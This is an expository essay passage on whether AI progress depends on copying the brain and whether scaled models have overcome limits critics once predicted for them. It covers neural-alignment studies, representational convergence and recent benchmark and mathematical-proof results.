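Some brain-like hardware would also lose the ability of digital machines to run exact copies of a trained system. If a chip computes with analogue currents, tiny differences between chips affect the results, so weights learned on one may not work on another. Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Developers could no longer copy one trained system a million times, and such copying is central to the argument that large groups of AI systems working as researchers could soon outperform people.

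### Living neurons on chips

Other groups use real neurons. In 2022 Kagan and colleagues, from the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrical signals indicated the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. Rallies became longer within minutes, though the cells still played poorly.

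In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling a machine based on this work, which it says can keep the cells alive for up to six months. Mattia Gazzola's team at the University of Illinois is connecting living neurons to artificial components, and he hopes the neurons will provide "creativity, curiosity, learning". So far the published demonstrations are simple games and pattern recognition, which ordinary software does far better. Living neurons are useful for studying how cells learn and respond to drugs, but there is no evidence yet that a more intelligent machine would need them.

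### Emulating a whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software, neuron by neuron. In principle this could produce human-level intelligence without anyone understanding how it works, provided the copy included every detail that matters.

The fruit fly is the most advanced animal with a complete wiring diagram of its adult brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published its map of about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a simulation with simple neurons that add up signals and fire at a threshold. When they activated the sugar-detecting neurons, the simulation correctly predicted many of the other neurons involved in feeding. For that behaviour, the wiring seems to have mattered more than the complex details that Beniaguev's team measured. The simulation is still far from a simulated fly that learns and behaves like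 a real one.

A wiring diagram isn't enough to reproduce an animal's behavior. The wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, was published in 1986, but researchers still can't reproduce everything the worm does. The diagram doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning or what the neuromodulators are doing.

The size of the human brain also makes it hard to map. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of images. A brain of 1.2 litres is 1.2 million times larger, so imaging all of it in the same way would produce about 1.7 trillion gigabytes. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) finds that a decade of large projects has given neuroscience much better tools, but that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially.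 Emulation may therefore arrive sooner or later than it now appears, but developers of language models have made progress without it.

### Feathers and aircraft

Many neuroscientists think these differences show what AI should borrow from the brain next. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) call for investment in research that combines neuroscience and AI. One of the 27 signatories was David Sussillo, who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta and also has a post at Stanford. The introduction to an interview with him in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (October 2026), suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term.

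*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) goes further, arguing that the main designs in AI's history, from the perceptron to the transformer, each brought abilities that enlarging the previous design could not, and that most of them drew on neuroscience. Image-recognition networks owe a great deal to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that a cat's visual system responds to increasingly complex features in stages. But Quanta Magazine notes that backpropagation, which trains those networks, was not directly based on the brain. This history shows that neuroscience has been a good source of ideas, but the next important one could come from elsewhere.

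Others compare the brain's details to a bird's feathers, which aircraft don't need to fly. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives the example of the transformer, which is surprisingly powerful but very unlike a brain. It has no internal activity that unfolds over time and cannot tell time. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta that AI is "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than recreating biology.

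The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* gives two replies to the comparison with flight. First, the Wright brothers did study birds closely. Second, aircraft designers don't aim to match everything a bird can do, whereas many AI researchers want to match or exceed everything a person can do. The second reply is better, because anyone who wanted an aircraft that could land on a branch, which an airliner can't do, might have to study birds again.

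The argument that machines can do without some features of the brain, as planes do without feathers, is strongest for abilities machines already have. Ramaswamy said in 2025 that artificial networks have no way to reason as a brain does. He may be right in a narrow sense, but they have since written difficult mathematical proofs without dendrites, neuromodulators or spikes. Machines are still bad at learning lasting lessons from little experience, and nobody can yet say which parts of the brain are necessary for that.

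## Whether trained networks come to represent the world as brains do

A network without dendrites, spikes or neuromodulators might still end up organising information as a brain does. Both have to recognise the same objects and understand the same sentences, and there may be only a few good ways to do that. If so, engineers wouldn't have to copy the brain's parts, because training would lead to much the same internal organisation anyway. Researchers test this idea by measuring neural alignment, which is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same input. (It has nothing to do with aligning AI systems with human values.)

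### How researchers measure neural alignment

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, used a method that researchers first developed for vision:

1. Record people's brain activity while they read or hear a set of sentences, then give the network the same sentences and record the activity of its units.
2. For each place in the brain, use some of the sentences to find the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches the brain's responses.
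3. Use those weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.
4. Divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any model could reach with such noisy recordings.

Suppose the fit gives one unit a weight of 2 and another a weight of −1. If a new sentence produces activities of 0.5 and 0.3 in these units, the predicted response is (2 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.7. If the predictions for all the new sentences correlate with the recordings at 0.24, and the noise ceiling is 0.32, the score is 0.24 / 0.32 = 75%.

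A network can therefore get a high score even when its predictions are weak. When the ceiling is 0.32, a perfect score means a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the recordings. The fitting also uses whichever units help with prediction and ignores the rest. So a high score shows that the network contains much of the information in the recordings, in a form that is easy to read out, but not that it produces that information the way the brain does.

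### Results for vision and language

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the pathway that recognises objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, including faces, chairs and boats. The team tested thousands of small networks on the same images. Networks that recognised the objects better also predicted the brain's responses better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among designs optimised for recognition.

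The team then built a larger network, guided only by how well it recognised objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in the inferior temporal cortex's responses, nearly twice as much as the best previous model, and its middle layers predicted responses well in an area earlier in visual processing. A hypothetical model given every object's category predicted the inferior temporal responses significantly less well, so the network must have captured something about them beyond the objects' categories.

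Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings from the brain's language areas. GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, matched the recordings best overall.

| What people did | Recording method | Noise ceiling | GPT2-xl's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read short passages | Brain scans | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Read single sentences | Electrodes | 0.17 | close to 100% |
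| Heard five-minute stories | Brain scans | 0.20 | 32% |

All three ceilings are far below the 0.82 that researchers have reached with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. The score for stories may be low because GPT-2 has difficulty following a long text.

Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), but performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, had no clear link to brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is probably also optimised for prediction. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites Antonello and Huth, who think the match comes from features that brains and models share rather than from a common goal. Learning to predict words may be a good way to acquire features useful for many purposes.

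GPT2-xl scored about 51% on average before any training, when its weights were still random, which was hard to explain on either account. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer's design might already resemble something in the brain.

### The critics' case

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that a network can predict brain activity well just because certain features happen to occur together in the inputs. If every round object in a set of pictures is red, and every red object is round, a network unit that responds to redness will perfectly predict the response of a brain cell that responds to roundness. Only a picture of an object with one feature but not the other, such as a red square or a blue ball, would reveal the difference. Collections of photographs contain many such coincidences, and adding more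 photographs of the same kind doesn't remove them.

Psychologists design experiments to separate features like these, and Bowers and colleagues pointed out that networks often fail them. In one experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a standard image-recognition network. A network can thus recognise ordinary photographs well without relying on the same evidence as people.

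A similar problem affects the language results. In 2024, Feghhi and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the 2021 study, re-examined the same three sets of recordings. Brain activity drifts slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other. Earlier studies had often put one sentence in the set used for fitting and its neighbour in the set used for testing. With that split, a trivial model based only on which sentences were close together in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. They also found that a sentence's length and position explained everything that untrained networks could predict. This largely explains how GPT2-xl could predict brain activity with random weights, and it removes much of the evidence that the transformer's design is brain-like.

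James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others replied to Bowers that neural networks are still the only models that can take any image and predict both the brain's response and the person's behaviour. They recommended adding the psychological experiments to the standard tests, so that better models can replace current ones. Some failures have also shrunk. In 2023 a Google team reported that a vision network with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time.

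More convincing evidence comes from experiments that use a model to control brain activity. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find new sentences that should strongly raise or lower activity in the language areas, and the sentences had those effects in people whose brain data the team had not used to fit the model. If the model had matched brain activity only by coincidence in one set of sentences, its predictions would probably have failed here. But a single feature that the model and the brain both represent, such as how surprising a sentence is, could be enough to produce the effect. The critics are right that alignment scores don't establish a common mechanism, although the scores do reflect some real similarity.

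### Does alignment rise with scale?

If networks became steadily more brain-like as they grew, developers might reach the brain's abilities just by enlarging them. But an ability that networks gain without becoming more brain-like doesn't depend on the kind of similarity these scores measure.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 vision networks of different sizes and designs, some on a single image per category and others on over a million images. They compared each network with recordings from four areas of the visual cortex. They also measured behavioural alignment, which is whether a network tends to confuse the same objects as primates do. With C as the training computation in units of 10¹³ FLOP, the results fitted these curves:

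behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

| Training computation (FLOP) | Behavioural alignment | Neural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.48 |

The last three rows go well beyond the experiments, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold there. Even if they do, behavioural alignment improves very slowly. Reaching 0.9 would take roughly 10³² FLOP, about 250,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Rounding in the exponent alone could change this figure by a factor of 50.

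The plateau in neural alignment appeared in every design tested. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, resembled the brain more than other designs before training, but the others caught up when they had enough data. Training without labels also led to a plateau. Adding data helped more than adding parameters. The best use of ten times the computation was about five times as much data and a network twice as large.

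At least in these experiments, the networks' behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates after their internal activity had almost stopped doing so. This is good evidence that a machine can recognise objects as people do without closely matching the visual cortex. It doesn't explain why the networks fail to match about half of the brain's consistent responses. Some of those responses may have nothing to do with recognising objects, or the brain may use a method that these networks never learn.

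Studies of language models had mostly found that larger ones predict brain activity better. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) found that the improvement stops early. The study tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters against brain scans of nine people listening to stories. In the model family it analysed most closely, the models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters had the same average score, 0.07 higher than the model with 1.5 billion. However, the models saw at most 20 words of context, while the listeners could follow the whole story, so the test would hardly show a larger model's better grasp of a long text.

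Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, for example by storing each weight less precisely. Compression damaged the models' knowledge of grammar and of how sentences connect, but most compression methods hardly changed the brain scores. A model can evidently lose some of its language ability without becoming less brain-like on this measure.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to lose their brain alignment while keeping their general ability to model language. They did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept their alignment, so the information that models share with the brain seems useful for language. But if a model with 3 billion parameters already has nearly all of this information, it can't explain why much larger models are so much better at mathematics and programming. A high brain score is therefore weak evidence of how close a model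 is to human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) predicts more convergence than these plateaus suggest. It proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they approach the same statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and networks gradually learn to represent the reality that produces them.

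Researchers have compared pairs of networks by checking which items each represents as most similar. For every picture in a collection, they listed the pictures that a vision model placed closest to it. They made the same lists from a language model given only the captions, and measured how much the two sets of lists overlapped. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, though they had been trained without images. Among 78 vision models, the ones that succeeded at more tasks also agreed more with each other.

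The overlap between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. If each list held ten pictures, two lists would share 1.6 on average. Random lists of ten from a collection of 1,000 would share 0.1, so the agreement is real, but most of each list is different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or a major disagreement.

They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world, in which certain networks learn to place two things close together according to

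similarity = log(P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

Here P is the probability of meeting something in a scene. Suppose apples appear in 1% of scenes, trees in 10%, and both together in 0.5%. The ratio is 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 5, so the similarity is 1.6. For unrelated things, the ratio would be 1 and the similarity 0. If every photograph and caption captured everything in its scene, photographs and captions would give the same figures, and a network could learn the same structure from either. Something like this happens in practice with colours. The arrangement of colours that a network learns from words that occur together resembles the one learned from images, and both resemble human perception.

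Real captions leave out most of a scene, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between image and language networks, as their argument predicts. They also acknowledge that networks may be converging partly because researchers favour similar designs and want human-like results.

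Later work has narrowed the claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between ability and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues chose. Gröger and colleagues (2026) retested the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the apparent convergence comes from chance correlations, which arise more easily as networks grow. That paper also points out that matching patterns can't establish what a representation is about, which is another form of the problem of the round red objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share much of their structure, but finds no reason to call it a copy of an underlying reality.

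Comparing networks with brains is another test. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the ideal representation, anything that moves networks towards it should also make them more like brains. The plateau in vision is evidence against this prediction, unless the brain's representation is far from ideal or the recordings are too limited to show further progress.

Huh and colleagues think their argument roughly fits the view that scale is enough, though not necessarily efficient. If they are right, developers need no particular kind of data or design to give a machine a good model of the world. But a shared representation would not by itself let the machine keep learning or plan over several years, the abilities that critics of scaling most often say are missing.

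### A workspace inside a language model

A network can also resemble the brain in how it uses information. Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processes work separately and outside awareness, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can use it. A person can describe this information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They calculated how small changes in a layer's activity affect the words the model outputs, immediately or later, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. This gave them one pattern of activity for each token in the model's vocabulary. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that can be formed by combining a few of these patterns.

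In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside it.

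The model could also use the J-space for calculations it did not write out. When the team told it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the pattern for "nine" appeared in the middle layers and the one for "seven" in later layers. Anthropic reports that when the team prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its higher-order abilities.

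Like the board in the Othello model, this structure developed during training without anyone designing it. The finding weakens the argument that machines need a specially built workspace to reason flexibly. But it doesn't show that every intelligent system needs a workspace, or that Claude's works like ours. The team compared the model with a theory of the brain, not with brain recordings. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, while information in the model passes through the layers once for each token. The model also has no obviously separate processors competing to enter the workspace.

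Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they warn that their method mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the models, although it invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

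### Training models on brain recordings

If brains hold useful information that models lack, training a model on brain recordings should improve it. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes doing this alongside ordinary training. Text shows which word a writer chose, but a brain recording might also show part of the process that led to the choice. Zheng and Meister's limit of ten bits per second applies to behaviour, so recordings could in principle get around it. One of Donoso's methods would use brain signals in reinforcement learning, and another would use them to guide a model's chains of reasoning. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

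A fair test would need at least two comparisons. The first would compare a model trained on the correct brain recordings with one trained on the same recordings matched with the wrong sentences, to show whether any gain came from the brain's response to the content. The second would compare the correctly trained model with one trained on ordinary data that cost as much to collect, to show whether the recordings were worth their cost.

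Some early results are encouraging. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* reports that models trained to increase their brain alignment did better on linguistic tasks than the original models in many cases. Donoso also cites a 2017 study by Spampinato and colleagues that used electrical recordings from the scalp to improve image recognition, but Li and colleagues later found that its results depended on having shown people all the images of one category together. This allowed a computer to identify the category from slow drifts in brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues found much the same mistake in the language studies.

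The small amount of data is another obstacle. Oota and colleagues fit their predictions to 3,737 brain scans, recorded during about two hours of listening to stories, while language models train on trillions of tokens. Each point in a scan also averages the activity of a huge number of neurons, so the data may lack much of what Donoso hopes to find. Recordings would therefore have to be extremely informative to make a difference, and Donoso suggests saving them for the few training steps where they would help most. Even if this works, a model might learn the same things from more text or from its own experience. Recordings of human brains also can't directly supply knowledge or skills that no human has.

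## Whether larger systems have overcome the limits predicted for them

Since at least 2020, critics have predicted that larger language models would never do particular things, and we can now check some of those predictions. Predictions about a specific task are the most useful. A general claim, such as that machines don't really understand anything, may be important, but no test result will settle it.

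### Four predictions

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and when it failed, they argued that the task was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 appeared the same year and, after seeing a few examples, correctly answered all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test. OpenAI had trained smaller versions in the same way, and the second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved them only about half the time. A larger network was therefore enough to overcome this limit, although Bender and Koller's broader argument about meaning doesn't depend on that limit.

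LeCun gave another example in an interview in January 2022. He said no text explains that pushing a table also moves the things on it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. About a year later, GPT-3.5 was correctly answering a question about his example. By then the example had appeared in text, so the model could have learned the answer from it, but later models can answer many new questions of the same kind. Moving real objects is much harder than answering questions about them, and it matters more to LeCun's case for world models.

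In May 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- explain what is happening in a film
- reliably answer questions about a novel
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The first two are hard to judge because he didn't say what would count as success. The one about proofs has nearly failed, since AI systems have converted some very long and difficult proofs, though they cannot yet convert every proof. On code, Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks. That is far more than 10,000 lines, but the AI started from a working program instead of a description. The prediction about the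 cook still holds.

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In June 2024 Chollet argued that enlarging language models would not be enough to solve them. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, trained with far more computation, scored 5% in 2024. Six months after Chollet's prediction, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. It had learned to produce long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had also trained it on some of the public puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle. Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs alone would not be enough.

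### Games without instructions

The foundation's newest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of small games. The player sees a coloured grid and can take a few simple actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Players have to discover both by trying things, then use what they learned to play later levels that add complications.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the basic rule is

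score = (human actions / machine actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 20 actions and a machine needs 40, the machine scores 25%. If it needs 200, it scores 1%. A very low score can therefore come from wasteful exploration as well as from failure. People can solve all of the games.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. ARC Prize measured Astra's score with its standard harness, the software that shows the model each screen, stores what has happened and carries out the model's actions.

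On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The extra 37 points came from better software around the same model, not from improvement over time. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it says that neither result shows that Astra is AGI.

### From set problems to open ones

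FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has problems that can take specialists weeks. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4's 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

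These scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Even if errors at that rate had lowered the 2025 model's score by 42 percentage points, its true score would have been only about 47%. OpenAI commissioned the original problems and has access to many of them, so proofs of open problems are better evidence.

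Such proofs need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SoylentNews reports that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the problem list's keeper had missed.

### The Navier–Stokes claims

For about ninety years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. This question is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can blow up. The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements as a solution, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that OpenAI claims to have proved the two in which a smooth outside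 force pushes the fluid.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set a new model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and that it solved one, Navier-Stokes. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said. The agents working on that problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the number a large model trains on, and the computing cost millions of dollars.

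People had already made much of the progress on closely related equations. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Tao, widely regarded as one of the best living mathematicians, explains that they extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with significant help from AI (Tao, 2026). OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours about the pair's work. It says its researchers and agents did not see that work before the pair released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

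On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a paper claiming that a fluid can blow up even without an outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while a standard formula predicts about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a million can't exceed about 550, and a similar limit holds however far one counts.

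Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050. An earlier proof doesn't contradict him, but he evidently didn't expect one within weeks.

CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps, including the right length for a chain of mathematical transformations. He admits he doesn't yet fully understand the result.

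He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. But someone still has to check that the proof is about the right statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file mistakenly defined every odd number as prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because any even number is 1 plus another odd number.

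*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities ruled this out. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had reviewed. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the proof's main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One team later compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and said it was correct.

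| Claim | Checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own Lean version | Appeared correct to mathematicians in November, but not fully vetted |
| Navier–Stokes without one (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 79-page paper | Numerical certificate unreleased in late November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Lean, with several independent checkers | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities; no prize decision in early December |

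Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* describes OpenAI's proof as apparently correct. CzechCrunch notes that experts had recently found faults in some of OpenAI's published Lean proofs, so a company's own Lean file isn't enough to show that a proof is right. Outsiders have done the extra checks for the Riemann hypothesis, and it would be very surprising if the proof turned out to be wrong. The Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, and include nothing about AI. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided what to do.

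It is less clear whether the machine produced a new idea, which would bear on the abstraction barrier. In March, Tao said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two fields. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Alpöge and Claude's proof looked quite different to Keating at first glance. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before anyone can tell whether it contains a new idea.

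Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, doubted that any person was about to find this proof. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a different, 900-page proof without AI. He released it early, with gaps, after Alpöge's announcement. If mathematicians can fill those gaps, Masullo was close to a proof.

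### How much of this was scale?

An experiment can show what scale contributed only if it changes scale and keeps everything else the same. The comparison between GPT-3 and its smaller versions comes close to this. None of the striking results from 2026 comes close, because companies rarely publish the size of their models and usually change several things at once.

OpenAI's new model may have been larger than Astra, better trained or both. It also ran code, searched stored information and worked in groups of up to 10,000 agents. This added a great deal of computation at answering time, but dividing the work well may also have mattered. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the earlier attempt on the Euler equations used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours, or around 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes run used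 up to 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI did not report trying the harder problem with the smaller group, so we can't tell what the extra agents added.

The Riemann proof is no easier to interpret. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis, though its attempt produced an advance on a related question. Three months later, an internal version of Claude succeeded, working with an expert who chose the approach and a checker that could reject every faulty step. The internal version, the expert or the checker could each explain the success.

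The record therefore gives little support to the claim that larger networks and more text are enough, and more to the broader scaling view, which also includes reinforcement learning and computation at answering time. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly while developers enlarged pretraining and quickly once they added reasoning, which fits that view well. But it leaves out harnesses, proof checkers and human direction, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness alone can contribute.

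### Why time horizons have become unreliable

METR designed its time horizon to put progress on a single scale. A model's horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, with length defined as the time skilled people need. METR measures or estimates that time for a set of tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

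METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and for most of those METR had to estimate the human time. If a set has five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. The result also depends on the curve METR fits to the data. In March it corrected one of its modelling assumptions, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

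A model with a longer time horizon can still fail at shorter tasks. In late 2025 METR's first estimate of the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but 27 minutes at 80%. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success rise by the same factor each time the task gets half as long. It took 3.4 halvings to go from even odds (50%) to four to one (80%), so reaching nine to one (90%) would take 5.4, which puts the 90% horizon at about seven minutes.

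The 80% horizon is also growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it doubles every 4.2 months. If it had kept growing at that rate from 27 minutes, the best models would now manage tasks of just over three hours at 80% reliability. That projected horizon would still be short for someone who wants to leave a system alone with a month's work.

### What machines still do badly

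Long research projects still seem to be a weakness, judging by the two rejected papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. The mathematical proofs were much longer projects, but a program could find the mistakes at every stage.

ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how well models learn during a task. With the standard harness, Astra lost over a third of the available points on games that people can solve without instructions. The other harness nearly closed the gap by managing the model's context better, which suggests Astra could work out the rules but had trouble keeping track of what it had learned. Neither harness changed the model's weights, so these games don't test whether a system can get better at a job over several months.

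AI is further from mastering physical work. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks, the winning robot program scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. That result is about a year old, and newer programs may do much better, but a real kitchen is harder than a simulated one because objects vary more and mistakes break things.

### Two readings of the record

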